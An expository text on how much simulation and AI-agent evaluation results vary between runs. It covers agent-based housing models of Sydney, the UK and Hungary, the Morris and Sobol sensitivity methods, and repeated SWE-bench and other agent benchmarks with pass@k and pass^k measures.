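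The Sydney searches give some idea of how uncertain h is. Averaged over α and β, the loss was low for h between −0.75 and 0 in 2006–2010, between −0.5 and 0.25 in 2011–2015, and between −0.2 and 0.05 in 2016–2019. The 2011–2015 range includes both negative and positive values, so the fit doesn't even show whether buyers follow the trend or move against it. The 2016–2019 range is narrow, and the loss climbs steeply above about 0.1. But the earlier model's value of 0.65 is far outside that range, so a precise estimate from one model doesn't guarantee that another model will give a similar value.

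Models with different structures can also fit the same prices. Evans and colleagues compared their network with one in which every area borders every other. Both matched citywide prices about equally well, while a version with a single market did much worse. The two networks differed in where people moved. In the fully connected one, many more first-time buyers from Canterbury-Bankstown bought homes in remote places such as Lithgow. Telling the two networks apart would therefore take more than citywide prices, and records of household moves could do it.

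A close fit therefore shows that a mechanism could have produced the recorded prices. To argue that it did, a modeller needs a result that holds across the versions that fit well, or further data that those versions predict differently. Evans and colleagues compared the model with local prices, which they had not used for tuning. At the end of the three test years, the R² between predicted and real prices across the areas was 0.92, 0.82 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. This supports the mechanism less than it seems to, because each area starts with its own recent sale prices, and expensive areas tend to stay expensive whether or not buyers follow trends.

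### The lowest loss missed the fall in prices

For 2006–2010, the simulation with the lowest-loss parameter values matched much of the training period but did not reproduce the fall in prices. Evans and colleagues had chosen their loss to favor well-timed peaks and dips, yet a path without the dip still had the lowest loss. They then required the simulated price to be higher at the midpoint of the training period than at its start and end, and took the lowest-loss values that met this requirement. The result has a higher loss but follows the rise and fall more closely.

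The rule uses only training months, so it gives the model no information about the test year. But Evans and colleagues selected the model for having a peak, so the peak can't also count as evidence that the model is right. The rule may also have changed the choice of h. The chosen value, −0.80, lies just outside the low-loss range, as one would expect if the rule had excluded better-scoring values.

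In the search, many different combinations of h, α and β also led to a peak and a dip. Evans and colleagues tentatively attribute these to mortgage rates and the size of mortgages relative to incomes, an explanation that doesn't depend on estimating h correctly.

### How much of the record lies inside the ensemble

Evans and colleagues counted how many of the real monthly prices fell within the ensemble's full range, from the lowest run to the highest, and then how many fell within bands around its mean.

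| Period | Within the full range of 100 runs | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 96% | 78% | 92% |
| 2011–2015 | 84% | 27% | 63% |
| 2016–2019 | 100% | 86% | 100% |

If the real history were just another run of the model, its price in any month would be equally likely to take any rank among the 101 values (100 runs plus the real price). It would be the highest or lowest with probability 2/101, so about 98% of months should fall within the full range of the runs. The expected share is 82% with 10 runs and 99.8% with 1,000. Adding runs can widen the range but never narrow it, and a single extreme run can widen it a lot. A model whose runs vary widely would therefore have close to 100% of months within its range for almost any history.

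The standard-deviation bands depend much less on the number of runs. In a bell-shaped ensemble, about 68% of months should fall within one standard deviation and 95% within two. When the observed history stays near the edge of the ensemble, as in 2011–2015, most months fall inside the full range but outside the narrower band. The model slightly underestimated growth towards the end of that period, and when runs lie close together, a small but lasting error is enough to put most months outside the band.

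The shares of 78% and 86% exceed the expected 68%, which could mean that the runs spread too widely, or could be chance. A price near the middle of the ensemble in one month will probably be near the middle in the next, so four years of monthly prices amount to only a few independent checks. A very wide ensemble can also do well on the narrower band, so both measures should be reported with the ensemble's width.

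The shares also cover whole periods, and Evans and colleagues used most of those months to choose the parameters. Each simulated household stands for 100 real ones, compared with ten in the earlier model. The simulation therefore has fewer sales, and the extra random error widens the ensemble, which makes it easier for the record to fall inside. Evans and colleagues found similar results at scales of 1:50 and 1:200, with large areas of overlap, but overlapping bands can still differ in width.

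Some of the model's errors have causes that no number of runs would reveal. In the 2009–2010 test year, actual prices rebounded faster than prices in the average run. Evans and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's omission of government stimulus after the financial crisis, such as grants to first-time buyers.

### Changing inputs one at a time and together

A good fit also does not show how strongly the results depend on each input. The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input from its baseline while holding the others fixed. Suppose y = x₁x₂, where both inputs range from −1 to 1 and have a baseline of 0. Raising either input alone to 1 leaves y at 0, because the other input is still 0. The one-at-a-time test therefore finds no effect, although raising both inputs to 1 takes y to its maximum.

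*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) uses geometry to show how much a test can miss by varying one input at a time. If three inputs are the dimensions of a cube, changing one at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. Such a sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten. In the paper's review of 280 highly cited papers, 42% failed to explore the inputs properly. An evaluator who varies one setting of an AI system at a time also risks missing what happens when several settings change together.

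A test around one point can also misjudge the importance of an input whose effect is nonlinear. Qian and Mahdi use the function Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, with inputs between 0 and 1. When all inputs start at 0.1, a 10% increase in X₄ raises Y by 8.33%, while the same increase in X₁ raises it by only 1.75%. But over the whole range, X₁ contributes slightly more to the variance of Y than X₄ (0.089 versus 0.083).

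The Morris method repeats one-at-a-time changes from many starting points:

1. Divide each input's range into levels and pick a random starting combination.
2. Change one input by a fixed step, and divide the change in the output by the step. The result is an elementary effect.
3. From the new point, change another input, and continue until each has changed once. With k inputs, this takes k + 1 evaluations of the model.
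4. Repeat from other random starting points.
5. For each input, calculate μ* (mu-star), the average size of its elementary effects ignoring their signs, and σ (sigma), their standard deviation.

For y = x₁x₂, the elementary effect of x₁ always equals x₂. Over many starting points it is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so μ* is 0.5, σ is about 0.58, and σ/μ* is about 1.15. The Morris method detects the effect that the simpler test missed. But y = x₁², which has one input and so no interaction, gives the same ratio, because its elementary effect is twice the midpoint of the step and is also spread evenly around zero. A high ratio means that an input's effect varies with the starting point, which can result from either interaction or curvature.

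Sobol indices separate the two. The modeller draws all the inputs at random, evaluates the model many times, and divides the variance of the output among the inputs and their combinations. The first-order index of x₁ is

S₁ = Var(E[y | x₁]) / Var(y).

The numerator measures how much y, averaged over the other inputs, varies as x₁ changes. For y = x₁x₂, this average is always zero, so both first-order indices are zero and the interaction accounts for all the variance. For y = x₁², S₁ is 1. *sensobol* (2021), which documents a software package for these calculations, explains the total-order index with an example of inputs that have no first-order effect. This index counts an input's own effect plus every interaction involving it. For y = x₁x₂, it equals 1 for both inputs.

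The answer depends on the ranges. If x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, each has a first-order index of 3/7, and their interaction accounts for only 1/7 of the variance.

Sobol indices also take many runs to compute. In *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations*, Garcia Sanchez, Lacarrière and colleagues (2012) estimate that a variance-based analysis of a model with 12 inputs needs 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as the Morris method. An emulator, a fast statistical approximation of a model, can reduce this number. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) analysed a ten-input model of material strength. An emulator built from 1,000 runs gave the same main and total indices as two million runs of the model itself. Their model always gives the same output for the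 same inputs, but a housing model's output varies from run to run, so each set of inputs may need many runs.

### Calm results near the fit and uneven ones across the range

Evans and colleagues tested the model's sensitivity both one parameter at a time and with the Morris method. In the one-at-a-time tests, varying the internal parameters inherited from the earlier model by up to 20% barely affected prices in most cases. But raising the factor that sets asking prices raised sale prices in proportion, and raising the threshold of the 60% rule, below which buyers stay out of the market, made prices higher and more volatile around the 2017 peak. They also varied h, α and β one at a time around their fitted values. The loss changed smoothly near those values, but there was a sharp transition where β rises above zero, close to the fitted 0.08 for 2006–2010.

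For the Morris method, they varied h, α and β over their full ranges from 20 starting points, which required 80 parameter settings per period. Dividing their σ by their μ* gives these ratios:

| Parameter | 2006–2010 | 2011–2015 | 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| β | 1.94 | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| α | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.46 |

Garcia Sanchez and colleagues classify a ratio below 0.1 as a nearly linear effect, and one above 1 as a sign of interactions or an effect that changes direction. All nine ratios exceed 1, but three only slightly. With 20 elementary effects per parameter, the estimate of σ alone is typically off by about 16%, so the true values of those three ratios could easily be below 1.

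The calm one-at-a-time results are compatible with the uneven Morris results, because even a strongly curved function looks straight over a short enough distance, and the Morris steps covered more than half of each parameter's range. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulation of heating in a block of 32 flats. When they cut most of the input ranges to a tenth, nearly all the effects became close to linear. The one-at-a-time results suggest that a small error in a single Sydney parameter would usually do little harm, but they don't rule out harm from larger errors or from errors in several parameters at once.

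The Morris ratios can't distinguish interactions among h, β and α from nonlinear effects. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues separated the two in a model with 12 inputs by using an extension that changes two inputs together and subtracts their separate effects. This took 5,760 runs for 66 pairs of inputs, whereas the three Sydney parameters form only three pairs. Chance can also inflate σ, because each elementary effect compares two noisy results. Magliocca, McConnell and Walls (2018), in *Integrating Global Sensitivity Approaches to Deconstruct Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities*, held the random seed fixed when they analysed a model of coastal housing development. That limits the noise, but the sensitivities then describe only one sequence of chance events.

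The Sydney analysis used the loss as its output, so the Morris results measure effects on the fit to recorded prices, not on the spread of the ensemble. A change in h could raise the loss by moving every run away from the record or by scattering the runs around it. The analysis therefore doesn't test Glavatskiy and colleagues' claim that strong trend-following and easy borrowing widen the ensemble.

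Testing that claim would mean using the standard deviation across runs as the output. With 100 runs at each of 80 settings, the test would take 8,000 runs per period, comparable to the 2,000-step search with several runs per step. But Magliocca and colleagues caution that variance can mislead when outcomes are skewed or form several clusters, and they recommend comparing whole distributions as well. If half the runs ended in a boom and half in a crash, the standard deviation would be large, but it wouldn't show that hardly any run ended near the average.

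## Housing models used by central banks, and when runs agree

Central banks use agent-based housing models to estimate what a limit on mortgage lending would do. They run a model with and without the limit and compare the results, so the variation between runs determines how small an effect they can detect. The UK models discussed here build on a model of Washington, D.C., that Axtell and colleagues presented in 2014. In that model, limits on loan size relative to home value affected the housing bubble more than interest rates did.

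### A lending limit in the UK model

Baptista, Farmer and colleagues (2016) adapted this approach in a Bank of England working paper, *Macroprudential policy in an agent-based model of the UK housing market*. Their model has 10,000 households, each representing 2,700 real ones. Some are buy-to-let investors, who buy homes to rent out. Unlike the Sydney models, this one isn't meant to reproduce particular years. Baptista and colleagues let it run for about 200 simulated years to settle, then study the booms and busts that follow.

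In one experiment, Baptista and colleagues capped new mortgages for owner-occupiers at 3.5 times the borrower's income, but let the bank exceed the cap on 15% of loans. Without the cap, the bank lends up to six times income. With it, many loans bunch just below 3.5, and the standard deviation of house price growth falls from 1.21 to 1.09 percentage points. The cap doesn't apply to buy-to-let investors, and average advances to them rise 7.7%, from 10,247 to 11,037. The researchers conclude that the cap dampens the cycle of boom and bust.

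The figures of 1.21 and 1.09 measure how much price growth varies over time, not how far apart the runs are. Baptista and colleagues say they simulated the model "multiple times", but they don't report the number of runs or how much the standard deviation differs between runs.

As a rough calculation, suppose each run lasts 45 years, or 180 quarters, like the sample run plotted in the paper. If growth in each quarter were independent of the last, chance alone would typically make the standard deviations from one run with the cap and one without differ by about 0.09. But growth in a housing cycle is persistent. With a correlation of 0.8 between successive quarters, 180 quarters carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the typical chance difference rises to 0.18. The cap's effect is only 0.12, so comparing one run of each configuration would get the direction of the effect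 wrong about a quarter of the time. With 50 runs of each, the typical chance difference would be below 0.03, and the effect would be clear.

Another experiment in the same paper would need far fewer runs. Raising the share of buy-to-let investors from about 4% of households to about 16% increases the standard deviation of quarterly growth from 1.2 to 2.3. Under the same assumptions, two runs would typically differ by 0.29 through chance alone, so one run at each share would almost certainly show the increase.

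### Why independent chance events cancel

Owners in the UK model sell their homes about once every 11 years, or roughly 47 sales of owner-occupied homes a month. If each owner decides independently, the monthly number typically differs from its average by √47, or about 7 sales, which is 15% of the total. If the model included all 27 million households, there would be about 126,000 sales a month and a typical deviation of 355, or 0.3%. The deviation grows with the square root of the number of households, N, while total sales grow in proportion to N, so the deviation as a share of sales shrinks as 1/√N.

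Baptista and colleagues partly corrected for the extra noise of a small market. Few homes of each quality sell in a simulated month, so the program pulls the average price at each quality level towards the pattern in real 2013 prices.

The cancellation depends on independence. Suppose every household looks at recent price growth before deciding what to do. A chance run of expensive sales then raises demand everywhere, which raises prices again. In a simplified version, growth next month is

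gₜ₊₁ = φgₜ + eₜ,

where gₜ is this month's growth relative to its long-run average, φ is the strength of the feedback, and eₜ is the combined effect of the households' independent chance events, with a standard deviation of σ/√N.

If φ is between 0 and 1, each disturbance fades, and the standard deviation of growth settles at

σ / √(N(1 − φ²)).

With φ = 0.9, the feedback makes fluctuations 2.3 times as large. They still shrink as the population grows, so runs of a large enough market will agree.

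If φ is greater than 1, a disturbance grows every month until something stops it, such as buyers running out of savings. A larger population makes the first disturbance smaller, but that only delays the divergence between runs. With φ = 1.1, a population 100 times as large delays it by ln 10 / ln 1.1, or about 24 months. Expanding the UK model to full scale, 2,700 times its current size, would delay it by about 41 months. After that, some runs are booming while others are in decline, and the gap between them depends on how high booms go, not on the number of households.

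The Sydney results fit this account, since the three periods shared a scale but differed in the strength of trend-following.

### Turning the shared signal off

Baptista and colleagues tested the shared signal by setting the expected growth of house prices to zero for every household. Independent chance events still occurred but no longer built up into a cycle, and the booms and busts almost completely disappeared. Small fluctuations remained, which they attribute to random terms in the rules and to frictions such as investors having to wait for a rental contract to end before selling. The number of buy-to-let investors also stopped having a significant effect on volatility.

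In the first Sydney model, a year of 5% growth raised the desired price by 80% in the period from 2016. With the UK model's parameter values, the same growth raises a household's desired spending by only about 0.2%. In the UK model, expected growth matters mainly because it makes owning look cheaper than renting and encourages investors to buy. An investor multiplies the expected gain by the ratio of the price to the down payment, so borrowing strengthens the response.

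Carro, Hinterschweiger and colleagues revised the model in *Heterogeneous effects and spillovers of macroprudential policy in an agent-based model* (2022), a paper for the Bank of Spain and the Bank of England. They removed past growth from the formula for desired spending because it did not significantly improve the fit to their data, but kept it in the choice between buying and renting. The cycles again disappeared when they switched off expectations.

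The cycles also disappeared when Carro and colleagues gave all households the same income, propensity to save and investor type. Identical households would reach their borrowing limits together, so demand would collapse soon after prices began to rise. When incomes differ, wealthier buyers and investors keep buying after others have dropped out, and the boom can continue. A shared signal therefore produces large swings only if enough households can still act on it. Lending limits restrict this ability, and Carro and colleagues find that capping loans relative to either the home's value or income tends to moderate the price cycle.

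The model was checked against UK data using the average of 50 runs. The simulated house price averaged £171,800 and sales averaged 100,000 a month, compared with £167,900 and 73,700 in 2011. The paper also reports the lowest and highest values for the real market between 2005 and 2014, but it gives only the mean for the model. Simulated sales are well within the real range of 51,600 to 149,400, but this is a lenient test because it compares an average over many simulated years with the extremes of one boom and bust.

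Carro and colleagues plot the price cycle from one "typical" 50-year run. An average of all 50 runs would have flattened the cycle, because their booms happen at different times. Plotting several runs, or the distribution of boom heights and lengths, would show both the cycle and how much it varies.

Two long runs of such a model can have nearly the same average price and volatility even if one is at a peak in the month when the other is at a trough. This difference in timing matters for a forecast of next year's prices, but not for an estimate of the long-run effect of a lending cap.

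### Four million households, forty times

Hungary's central bank has a model that includes all of the country's roughly 4 million households, which avoids the noise of a scaled-down population. Mérő, Borsos and colleagues describe it in *A High Resolution Agent-based Model of the Hungarian Housing Market* (2022). They built it from records of loans, pensions and property sales. The simulation starts in 2018, and they compared averages of ten runs with data for 2018 and 2019. They report that averages of five runs were much less stable, while using more than ten made practically no difference.

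They also ran the model 40 times with its original parameters and drew a box plot of each output. For most outputs, the plotted range was less than 10%, and it almost never exceeded 20%. If the plots follow the usual convention, this range excludes any outliers. Prices and sales in the least developed regions typically varied most.

In a sample of 40 from a bell-shaped distribution, the range is on average 4.3 times the standard deviation, so a range of 10% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.3%. A single run would usually be within a few per cent of the ensemble's average, which is a small error for most purposes.

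It is less clear that the number of households made the runs agree. If sales were independent, the range over 40 runs would be about 2% for the national total of about 45,000 sales a quarter, and about 7% for Northern Hungary, which has about 3,500. The reported limit of 10% is therefore consistent with independent sales in a small region, but it is too loose to show whether the national total varies more than it would if sales were independent.

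Other features of the model also make its runs more likely to agree. Economic growth, inflation, the base interest rate and the probability of losing a job all come from outside the model, so no run has a recession that another avoids. Owner-occupiers become willing to pay more and less particular the longer they search for a home, not because prices are rising. Each household responds to its own wait, although a tight market lengthens the wait for everyone. Investors do respond to expected price gains, so some shared feedback remains.

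Mérő and colleagues compared this impatience with trend-following in a smaller version of the model that uses invented data. Without credit limits, trend-following turned households' individual shocks into long, large cycles, because buyers could pay very high prices. Credit limits weakened these cycles. This fits the finding that easy borrowing helped to widen the spread of the Sydney ensemble, but the evidence is thin, because the analysis used only 1,500 months of prices for each case, enough for four to eight cycles of 16 to 32 years.

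They used the same small version to test the effect of scale, running it three times with 500,000 people and three times with 50,000:

| Result | 500,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average house price (million forints) | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Sales per month | 955 | 33 |
| Share of listed flats that sell | 27.2% | 1.1% |
| Correlation of prices from one month to the next | 0.94 | 0.04 |

The smaller market had a tenth of the larger one's people but only 3% of its sales. Buyers in this model rarely bid on a flat unless it is close to their ideal, and with fewer flats on offer they seldom find one. More runs of the small market would measure its average more precisely, but that average would still be wrong for the large market. Mérő and colleagues don't report how far apart the three runs were at either size, so the experiment shows that scale changes the average but doesn't show whether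 runs of a larger market agree more closely.

### Changing sixty parameters at once

The Hungarian model has 60 calibrated parameters. To test them together, Mérő and colleagues changed each by a random amount of up to 10% and ran the model 40 times, then did the same with changes of up to 20%. The ranges of the outputs widened, though by less than the largest change to the parameters.

They then used Welch's test, which checks whether two samples have the same mean without assuming equal variances. In the first quarter of 2018, the 10% changes significantly altered the means of 19 of the 20 quarterly outputs at the 5% level. A year later, only four differed significantly. Mérő and colleagues attribute the early differences to the time the model takes to settle. The deviations grew again in the last two quarters of 2019, when the simulation ends, so it is unclear whether they would have kept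 growing.

These tests compare only the centres of the ensembles. Random changes that are equally likely to raise or lower a parameter can spread the runs more widely without moving the average, and neither Welch's test nor the test of medians is designed to detect that wider spread. A non-significant result also doesn't establish that two means are equal, because 40 runs may be too few to detect a small difference.

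For the sensitivity analysis, Mérő and colleagues reduced the 60 parameters to four groups and calculated Sobol indices, using up to 1,530 simulations. The parameters for households' minimum consumption had the largest effect on most outputs. Those for buying homes as investments strongly affected prices in almost every region. For sales of new flats and for prices and sales in some regions, the total effects were much larger than the first-order effects, which they interpret as a sign of strong interactions.

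Chance could produce part of that gap, just as it can inflate σ in the Morris method. Mérő and colleagues estimated each total effect from the squared difference between two simulations in which only one group of parameters had changed, so if the seeds also differed, random variation would look like an interaction. The noisiest outputs are the most exposed to this problem. Some of the least reliable indices were for Northern Hungary, where sales are few. Running each parameter setting with several seeds would separate chance from interaction.

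### Policy effects beside the variation between runs

Mérő and colleagues also measured the effect of a rule that makes the bank tighten its lending standards when unemployment rises. They compared ten runs with the rule to ten without it. In 2020, when the pandemic hit the economy, the rule reduced sales by 5% and new housing loans by 7%. With the rule, sales in 2022 were 1% higher and new loans were 2% higher, which they describe as a correction.

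If each output has a standard deviation of 2.3% across runs, the averages of two sets of ten runs typically differ by about 1% by chance. The effects in 2020 are much larger than that, but the 1% rise in sales in 2022 is not. For 2018 and 2019, when the economy was growing and the rule had little to respond to, the reported differences in sales and loans were all 0%. Unless the two sets of runs shared seeds, this suggests that chance differences in these national totals may be smaller than 1%. They could be larger in later years, because the runs have had more time to diverge.

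The following table estimates what would have happened with only one run of each configuration. The Hungarian rows use the 2.3% standard deviation, and the UK rows assume 45-year runs with persistent growth, as before.

| Change to the model | Reported effect | Typical chance difference between two runs | Chance that one pair points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: cap on loans relative to income | Volatility falls by 0.12 points | 0.18 points | 26% |
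| UK: four times as many buy-to-let investors | Volatility rises by 1.1 points | 0.29 points | Below 0.1% |
| Hungary: stricter lending, sales in 2020 | −5% | 3.3% | 6% |
| Hungary: stricter lending, sales in 2022 | +1% | 3.3% | 38% |

The wide Sydney ensemble is a poor guide to agent-based models in general, because the other two Sydney periods had narrow ensembles and most outputs of the Hungarian model vary by only a few per cent between runs. A single run of the Hungarian model would give a good idea of the level of prices and the number of sales. It would still be unreliable for measuring an effect of 1%, because runs can differ by more than that.

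## Single coding agents run ten times on the same tasks

Running a single AI agent repeatedly on the same software bugs gives a baseline for how much results vary when agents don't influence one another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran such agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real issues in software projects on GitHub. The agent edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether it has resolved the issue.

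### Sixty thousand attempts

The study used three models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it with extra training for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and the larger coding model Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass back the results. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold, and R2E-Gym has more features. Each combination ran at the temperature the model's developers suggest and again at temperature 0. The study ran each of these 12 configurations ten times, with one attempt per task in each run, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

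The table gives the average share of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
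| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Each configuration's best and worst scores across its ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One run of each is enough to show that Devstral-2 does far better with nano-agent than with R2E-Gym, because the gap is almost 29 points. But papers often report gains as small as 31% to 33%, which single runs can't confirm. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by at least two points about 35% of the time.

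At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, but rounding errors can swap two tokens that are nearly tied. The rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can change with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling. The standard deviation was not smaller at temperature 0 in any of the six pairs, and it was larger in four. An estimate from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so those increases may be chance. For DeepSWE-preview, temperature 0 also cut the score by 11 to 15 points. An evaluator who chose it for reproducibility would have measured a much weaker agent, and the scores would still have varied between runs.

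According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of ability, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws don't explain why the same agent scored differently on the same tasks and tests, but they may have affected how much its scores varied, since an agent that has memorised a solution will succeed nearly every time.

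### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Three measures describe an agent's record over repeated attempts. The first, pass@1, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. Suppose an agent attempts each task m times and succeeds c times on a given task. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for that task are

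pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

and the benchmark's figures are the averages over all tasks. The first formula subtracts the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. The second is the share that contain only successes.

If an agent attempts a task four times and succeeds twice, there are six possible pairs of attempts. The task scores 5/6 on pass@2 because five of those pairs include at least one success, and 1/6 on pass^2 because only one pair includes two.

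| Agent | Successes out of 4 on each task | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4, 2, 0 | 50% | 61% | 39% |
| Erratic | 2, 2, 2 | 50% | 83% | 17% |

One attempt per task can't tell these agents apart, because both solve half the tasks on average.

With R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, it would solve about 78 of the 500 tasks every time, 187 some of the time and 236 never. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. If each task always had the same outcome, both would be 34.4%. DeepSWE-preview is between these extremes, since it reliably solves or fails many tasks but its success on many others depends on chance.

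Other agents show similar gaps. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* measured how often an agent at Adobe found the right page of product documentation over ten runs of 739 questions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested newer models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in simulated business software.

| System | Attempts per task | Average attempt succeeds | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
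|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Adobe's documentation agent | 10 | 61.5% | 69.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.2 on business tasks | 20 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 8.7% |

The gap between the last two columns grows with the number of attempts, so the rows are not a ranking. Within the business benchmark, the order of the models depended on the measure. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with an estimated 46.9%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.6%.

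A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. A developer with good automated tests can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes. Someone who asks an agent to file an expense claim usually can't do that, and needs the first attempt to work.

Stronger models may give more consistent results across runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose software failures, with three passes per model. Moving from the weaker model, Luna, to the stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points, while the share solved in some passes but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. On Luna, the coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three passes, so a comparison based on one pass could easily have given the opposite result.

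### Where two runs part

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so once two runs differ by a single token, the differences can build up. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the first difference usually appears within the first few percent of a run. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0.

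One example is a task to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. In the first run, the model then wrote that it would search for the class, and in the second, that it would check the Django source code. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

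The example shows how a small difference can grow, but not how often it does. Nearly all pairs of runs differ early, including pairs where both runs succeed or both fail, so an early difference alone can't explain why two runs end differently.

The Adobe study comes closer because it excluded pairs of runs whose answers meant the same thing. Ten runs per question give 45 pairs, or 33,255 in all, and a language model judged the answers to be different in 8,092 of them, about 24%. In 44% of those pairs, the runs first diverged in how they searched for documents. The most common difference, found in 20% of the pairs, was the number of searches the agent launched at once in the first round. The first difference may not have caused the difference in answers. Fixing the number of searches and repeating the runs would test this, and the study proposes that kind of experiment but didn't carry it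 out.

### How much of the variation is chance

The Sydney researchers changed inputs to see what widened their ensembles. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on agents that must find and operate a specialist scientific model, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied how much they told the agent, how it reasoned, how firmly they prompted it to check its work, its time limit and the size of its language model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 runs.

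They then split the variance of the scores into a part between configurations and a part within them. The share due to chance is

within-configuration variance / (between-configuration variance + within-configuration variance).

Across the three tasks where the specialist model outperforms the language model, this share was about 54% among genuine attempts, meaning runs that scored clearly above a trivial answer. Among all completed runs, it was about 61%.

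Like a Sobol index, the share depends on the range of inputs. The configurations here ran from no help at all to a complete recipe, and more similar configurations would have explained less of the variance. The share also depends on what is being compared. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated runs of the Claude model Sonnet on 87 tasks and found that chance accounted for only about 22% of the variance. The rest of the variance in that study came from differences between easy and hard tasks, so neither percentage is a general property of AI agents.

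Chance variation also differed between configurations. On the redshift task, agents with the complete recipe all matched the specialist's published method, with an R² of 0.753. Agents with no extra information usually did worse than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy, which gives an R² of 0. Across the tasks, configurations with higher scores tended to vary less.

The effect of the time limit also depended on what the agent had been told. Without extra information, raising the limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the average R² from −0.43 to −0.71. When the agent knew how to load and call the specialist model, the same change raised it from −0.61 to −0.38. With the complete recipe, the change made no difference. An evaluator who tested time limits only on uninformed agents would have concluded that extra time makes results worse.

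### Steady averages over unsteady tasks

*MM-ToolSandBox* provides good evidence that one run can separate strong models from weak ones. Its repeated runs had standard deviations of about one point, while scores across models ranged from 11.6% to 48.8%, and the repeats didn't change the ranking. The evidence is weaker for close competitors, because the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation based on three results runs from about half the estimate to six times it. The top two models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were 0.7 points apart, and neither was among the two models run repeatedly.

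*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build and update web applications, supports the same distinction. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were only 0.001 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, but each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs. The gaps between groups of stronger and weaker models were at least 0.05. A small spread isn't always a good sign. Coding agents in *SWE-NFI* (2026) produced nearly the same average improvement across five runs, but the paper notes that some did so because they consistently achieved little.

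An agent's average success rate can stay steady between runs while results on individual tasks change, because the gains and losses largely cancel. *WatchPoint* (2026) happened to run one web-development agent twice under equivalent conditions, at temperature 0. Of 980 tasks, 113 switched between success and failure. If each was equally likely to switch in either direction, the two totals would typically differ by about 11 tasks (√113), or 1.1 percentage points. On one project, though, the success rate went from 30% to zero.

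The same cancellation applies to partial scores. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), a coding agent did 43 tasks on large existing code bases, three times each. The score for a single task had an average standard deviation of 8.8 points. If the tasks vary independently, the average over all 43 has a standard deviation of roughly 8.8 / √43, or 1.3 points. When the judge scored the same work again, the standard deviation was only 2.4 points, so most of the variation came from the agent's work.

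The results on SWE-bench Verified also fit this explanation. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, independently of the others, its overall score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The measured standard deviation is lower, at 1.5 points, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, and those tasks add little variation.

### One attempt at one task

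A company whose agent handles thousands of separate requests can expect a steady success rate, as on a large benchmark. But each customer gets one attempt at one request, and if it fails, other customers' successes don't help. A company that gives an agent a single large project also depends on one attempt, as does anyone who relies on one long episode among interacting agents, where one agent's early mistake can also spread to the others.

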